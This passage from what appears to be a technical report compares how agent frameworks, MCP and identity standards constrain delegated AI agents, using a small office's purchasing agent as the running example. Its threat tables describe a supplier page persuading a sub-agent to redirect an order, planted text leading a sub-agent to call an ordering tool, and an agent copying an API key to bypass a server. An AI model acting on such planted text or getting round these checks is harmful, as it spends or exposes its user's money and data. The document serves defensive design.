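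Nobody can take information back in the same way. If the purchasing agent told Supplier A that Ana had 400 euros to spend, the supplier can use that in its next quote. If the agent read the office's invoices, revocation can block it from opening them again, but the contents may remain in its notes, in a sub-agent's context or in the model provider's logs. Deleting the known copies reduces the risk, but others may exist.

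The commit point for a message is the moment it leaves the office's control, so the check has to happen before sending. For a document, the check has to happen before the agent reads it, because the text is disclosed as soon as it reaches the model. A later approval step can stop the agent from forwarding an invoice to a supplier, but the agent will already have seen the invoice.

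## How far frameworks, protocols and standards provide the four properties

Many of the mechanisms described so far exist only as prototypes or drafts. A developer building Ana's purchasing agent today would probably start with a popular framework, connect the agent to her suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and rely on whatever protection the framework and MCP provide by default.

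### Eight requirements for an untrusted model

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) tested that default protection against an attacker who controls everything the agent's language model writes. A system passes only if the agent still cannot exceed the authority it received or use a stolen credential from another program, and every action leaves a record of who was responsible. They trust the identity provider, the checkpoints and the cryptography.

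They consider four threats, which could affect Ana's purchase as follows:

| Threat | Example |
|---|---|
| Confused deputy | A supplier's page persuades the ordering sub-agent to send the toner to another address |
| Token theft | A thief finds the purchasing agent's token in a log and uses it from another machine |
| Privilege escalation | Planted text leads the price sub-agent to call the ordering tool |
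| Compromised sub-agent | An attacker takes over a sub-agent that holds the office's full supplier key |

From these threats they derive eight requirements, each of which is close to one of the four properties:

| Requirement | Nearest property |
|---|---|
| R1. Every hand-over traces back to a person's grant | Attested |
| R2. Each hand-over can only narrow authority | Bounded |
| R3. A token works only for the program it was issued to | Attested |
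| R4. Credentials last a short time | Bounded |
| R5. Keys and secrets change automatically | Attested |
| R6. A revocation promptly reaches every checkpoint | Revocable |
| R7. A tamper-evident record covers every privileged action | Attested |
| R8. Infrastructure outside the model decides what to allow | Resource-enforced |

Dantuluri and Sundi consider R8 the most important, because a model that controls access will grant it if hijacked. But a system could meet all eight requirements and still fail Ana, because none of them calls for a shared total across several sub-agents or a fence that stops an order already in a supplier's queue.

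### Four systems and seven standards

Dantuluri and Sundi tested LangGraph 1.2.10 by running a real workflow, with a script in place of the model, and observing whether forbidden tool calls went through. They inspected the code that runs tools in CrewAI 1.15.13 and AutoGen 0.7.5, and read MCP's authorization rules of July 2026. They also rated existing standards by what each can provide. The table below combines the main results.

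| System | Bounded: narrows each hand-over | Attested: traces the grant to a person | Attested: ties the token to its holder | Enforced outside the model | Revocable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen | No | No | No | No | No |
| MCP | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Ratings conflict |
| OAuth 2.1 | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Token exchange | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
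| SPIFFE | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| DPoP, mutual TLS | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Macaroons, Biscuit | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |

The three frameworks provided none of the eight requirements by default, and their stop controls had the faults that Khan found. Their makers do not present them as authorization systems, and developers who use them can add checks. But if a developer adds none, every decision is left to the model. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an independent audit that Dantuluri and Sundi cite, reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph, LlamaIndex and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three could limit which tools an agent may call, but none rechecked the values in each call by default. Ana's agent, if allowed to use the ordering tool, could therefore place an order without any check on the total.

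Some of the ratings are debatable. MCP gets partial credit for tying tokens to their holders because each token works at only one server, but anyone who steals a token can still use it at that server. Macaroons get full credit for tracing a grant to a person, although a macaroon does not record which agent added a condition. The paper rates MCP twice, and the two ratings differ on three requirements. In one, MCP gets partial credit for key rotation and revocation but none for an audit record. In the other, it gets partial credit for an audit record but none for rotation or revocation.

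No standard in the table covers all four properties, and Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard way to combine them for hand-overs between agents. At each hand-over, such a combination would have to produce a token that is narrower than the last, tied to the sub-agent, short-lived and checked outside the model. Niyikiza and Hassan attempt much of this in their drafts, but neither draft is a standard.

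### A broker that combines the parts

To show that the existing parts fit together, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker, a checkpoint between agents and tools, in about 160 lines of Python. It would handle Ana's purchase in five steps:

1. Each agent proves its identity with a SPIFFE-style credential.
2. Ana logs in, and the broker creates a token for the purchasing agent that traces back to her login.
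3. To hand over work, the purchasing agent asks the broker for a narrower, short-lived token tied to the ordering sub-agent. Only the program that a token belongs to can ask for this.
4. Every tool call goes through the broker. It checks the signature, the revocation status, the sender's identity and the conditions, and records the delegation chain.
5. When Ana revokes a token, the broker also rejects every token derived from it.

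In the baseline built for comparison, the first agent receives one broad bearer token, passes it unchanged to its sub-agents and lets the model decide what to do.

| Test | Baseline | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| Four threats | All succeed | All blocked |
| Eleven attacks on the broker's own design | Not tested | All blocked |
| 200,000 random or altered tokens | Not tested | None accepted |
| Actions within reach of a compromised sub-agent, out of 8,100 | 8,100 | 1.5 on average |
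| Stolen token presented with the victim's identity | Not tested | Attack succeeds |

The baseline was certain to fail because its designers left out all eight protections. The forgery result is also unsurprising, since a random guess at an HMAC signature has almost no chance of success. It shows mainly that the signature check has no gross error.

The figure of 1.5 actions comes from 2,000 randomly generated cases and equals the average size of the tasks that the sub-agents received. A compromised sub-agent behind the broker would have more reach if its task were larger, but its reach does not depend on the size of the organisation. If Ana's office connected ten more services, a sub-agent with a broad bearer token would gain access to all of them, but the access of a sub-agent behind the broker would not change.

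The attack in the last row succeeds because proof of possession cannot detect a stolen identity. Dantuluri and Sundi assume that identities are not stolen, so anyone who deploys such a broker also has to protect the system that issues them.

Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and creating a token for a hand-over took 5.4 microseconds. Network delay would be much longer than either if the broker ran on another machine. The check is still fast compared with asking a second model to inspect a request for dangerous content, which takes about 190 milliseconds in the company's commercial product.

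Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells that product, LLM Shield, as a way to meet the same requirements. They did not release the broker, so nobody else can rerun the tests. They tested it without a live model and have not connected it to any of the frameworks. The broker represents each action as a tool and a resource, so a real deployment would need more software to translate an order, including its total, correctly into that form. Even then, a confused deputy could misuse authority within its grant.

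### What MCP requires

An MCP server is a program that offers a service's functions to agents as tools, and the agent's software connects to it through an MCP client. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) treats the server as an OAuth resource server. If Supplier A ran one, Ana's agent would connect to it like this:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and points to a document that names the supplier's authorization server.
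2. The client asks that authorization server for access. It must name Supplier A's server as the place where it will use the token.
3. Ana logs in and approves the request.
4. The client checks which authorization server the reply came from, then exchanges the authorization code for a token.
5. The client attaches the token to every request. Supplier A's server must reject any token that was issued for a different service, and it must not pass tokens on.

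The fifth step makes the audience check mandatory, which prevents the forwarding problem that Supplier A's delivery company illustrated. The check in the fourth step is newer. It is meant to stop a client that deals with several authorization servers, one of which may be dishonest, from sending a code to the wrong one. If the reply contains an issuer's name, the client must compare it with the name it expected. But the rules only recommend that authorization servers include the name, and if a server has not announced that it does, the client accepts a reply without one. A future revision should make the name compulsory.

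In the same revision, Model Context Protocol (2026) also prohibits a client from reusing the credentials it received from one authorization server at another. If Supplier A changes its authorization server, the agent's client must register again.

### What MCP leaves out

Authorization is optional in MCP. A server that uses web connections should follow MCP's authorization rules if it supports authorization. A server that runs on the user's own computer and exchanges text directly with the client should not follow them, and should instead take its credentials from its environment, for example from a setting that contains an API key. An agent that can read that setting can copy the key and bypass the server.

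MCP relies on bearer tokens and scopes, which have the same weaknesses here as elsewhere in OAuth. According to Dantuluri and Sundi, its rules also provide no way to narrow a grant each time it is passed on or to show which agent delegated to which. If the purchasing agent gives its token to the ordering sub-agent, Supplier A cannot tell which of the two is using it.

Scopes can also accumulate during a job. Suppose the purchasing agent starts with permission to read prices and later tries to place an order. The server rejects the request and identifies the missing scope. Model Context Protocol has the client request a new token with both the old scopes and the new one, so that it keeps access it may still need. If the agent later needs an old invoice, its token will then allow it to read prices, place orders and open invoices. This saves Ana from approving the same access twice, but PORTICO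 does the opposite and removes each permission when its part of the job ends. A client could limit the risk of accumulated permissions by keeping a separate token for each stage.

The rules don't cover how the authorization server works internally, so whether Ana can cancel a token, and how quickly Supplier A learns of the cancellation, depends on the server the supplier chose. This may explain why the paper's two ratings of MCP differ on revocation.

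### How deployed servers authenticate

Many operators do not use the protection that MCP already offers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) examined 7,973 live servers, and Dantuluri and Sundi report that more than 40 percent of them exposed their tools with no authentication. The study also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

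These figures are better evidence about current practice than a reading of the specification, because they come from running systems and a separate team. They don't show how much harm is possible, since a server that offers public weather data doesn't need to identify its users, and a flaw may be minor or hard to exploit. But a supplier that accepts orders does need to authenticate its users, and the second result suggests that adopting OAuth doesn't ensure it will do so correctly.

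Users also undermine the controls. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes people handing their own credentials to agents as a common pattern, but gives no figures. Another common pattern is to run an agent on a person's computer under that person's account. In both cases, the agent in effect impersonates the person. NIST recommends a restricted environment for agents that run on a person's own computer.

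### Proposals and their formal status

The proposals by Niyikiza, Nelson, Cruz, Sweeney and Schrock are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). These drafts have no formal standing in the IETF's standards process and expire after six months unless a new version replaces them. A working group may later adopt a draft, but an adopted draft is still not a standard and can change or be abandoned.

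*Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), an individual draft with editors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Okta and two other companies, describes a way for agents to get access without an administrator registering each one. Suppose Ana's office runs its agents on a hosting platform. The platform signs a statement that identifies one agent by a code it never reuses. The agent presents the statement to a supplier's authorization server, which somebody has configured once to trust the platform. The server applies its own policy and can issue a token even if the agent has never contacted it before.

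That would suit sub-agents that exist for seconds, but the draft covers only agents that act on their own behalf, not on behalf of a person such as Ana. It could, however, work alongside a delegation mechanism. Its editors call it exploratory and say it does not represent their employers' plans.

The IETF's WIMSE working group develops identities for programs that run across several systems. A draft in the group describes an AI Identity Management System, which would extend this work to agents. NIST lists WIMSE among the emerging standards that build on SPIFFE and OAuth.

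Two different proposals use the name AAuth. In the one that Zagidulin and Caballero evaluate, an agent provider gives each agent a signed identity, and the agent signs its requests. A "Person Server" can vouch for the agent's authority, and hand-overs go through this server and a "Mission Log". Ana would have one place to record and cancel what her agents may do, though whoever ran it could see the whole delegation chain. A supplier can check signatures with stored keys, and should keep using them for up to 24 hours if it can't fetch new ones. A withdrawn key could therefore work for most of a day during an outage. The other AAuth is an OAuth extension for agents that people reach by telephone or text message, where nobody can use a login page.

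The OAuth working group is also reconsidering its methods. Flanagan (2026) reports in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that a meeting in September 2026 examined a new form of proof of possession based on HTTP Message Signatures, an existing standard for signing web requests. Such a signature can also cover a hash of the order, which DPoP does not require. Flanagan cautions that a proposal may be presented at these meetings without the group having accepted it.

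Work on record-keeping standards is at an earlier stage. In November 2026, the IETF held a "birds of a feather" session in San Francisco called AUDIT to discuss whether and how to standardise audit records. Such sessions test interest in a topic before a working group exists. The agenda covered a draft charter and three uses: records for individual users, for companies that set up cloud services, and for audio and text. It excluded presentations of proposed solutions.

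NIST began in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out design principles. These are advice and not a NIST standard, because they were published as a blog post.

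| Work | Property it would mainly support | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Identity Management System | Attested | Draft in the IETF's WIMSE group, not a standard |
| AAuth with a Person Server | Attested, revocable | Proposal, not a standard |
| AAuth for telephone and text | Attested | Proposal, not a standard |
| Workload Authorization Grant | Attested | Individual Internet-Draft with no formal standing |
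| Proof of possession with HTTP Message Signatures | Attested | Under discussion in the OAuth group |
| AUDIT | Attested, through records | Exploratory session, not a working group |
| NIST's design tenets | Guidance on agent identity | Blog post |

Most of this work concerns who an agent is and who is responsible for it. For spending limits, shared totals and queued work, developers still have to rely mainly on research prototypes and individual drafts.

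### New protocols or a combination of old ones

NIST argues for building on existing standards, though it expects them to evolve. Shared passwords, permanent keys and overly broad access have been problems in identity systems for decades, and standards for narrow, short-lived tokens that work at only one service are already available. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, published by the Agentic AI Foundation, takes the same view of MCP. The six main authorization changes in the July revision all apply established OAuth practice. Reusing that practice also lets a company keep its existing login systems and procedures.

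Zagidulin and Caballero prefer capability systems because they consider identity-based ones vulnerable to the confused deputy problem. In two capability designs, zCaps and UCANs, the purchasing agent could sign a narrower permission for its sub-agent without contacting any server, whereas OAuth and AAuth require a server at every hand-over. They also consider bearer tokens too dangerous to use at any layer, which would exclude MCP's current rules.

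Capability systems also have weaknesses. The UCAN specification does not define what a service should do when a network failure cuts it off from the source of revocation messages. KYA-OS, a stricter related design that works with MCP servers, treats a permission as revoked when the service cannot reach the list that would confirm its status, and its highest conformance level requires a fresh check. This protects Ana after a permission is withdrawn, but it makes the service depend on a server again.

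In a comment on NIST's post, a reader from Hushmesh, a company working on such a system, argued for a new architecture on different grounds. An agent is only as trustworthy as the people, computers and key storage behind it. When agents from several companies work together, a supplier depends on all of these without being able to verify them. Remote attestation can verify some of the computers, but no token in current use shows how carefully a company guards its keys.

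The disagreement is smaller within a single organisation, where one server can issue every token and record every hand-over. This fits South's finding that OAuth already works well in that setting. The disagreement matters more for a delegation chain that crosses several companies, where no single server has everyone's trust. Even combining existing standards then requires new agreement, because the companies have to settle on one token format and one meaning for each limit. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker shows that the parts can work together in one program, but not that separate companies would combine them in the same way.

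A new protocol would not solve the deployment problem either. In its comments to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) describes a mismatch between the detailed control that people and agents expect and the identity systems that organisations have. A supplier that has not set up OAuth correctly is unlikely to do better with a newer, less familiar system.

NIST acknowledges that consumer services face a harder problem than companies managing their own agents. An online shop has little control over the agents its customers use. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but this work is at an early stage. NIST expects people to keep sharing their passwords with agents unless the secure method is also the easy one.
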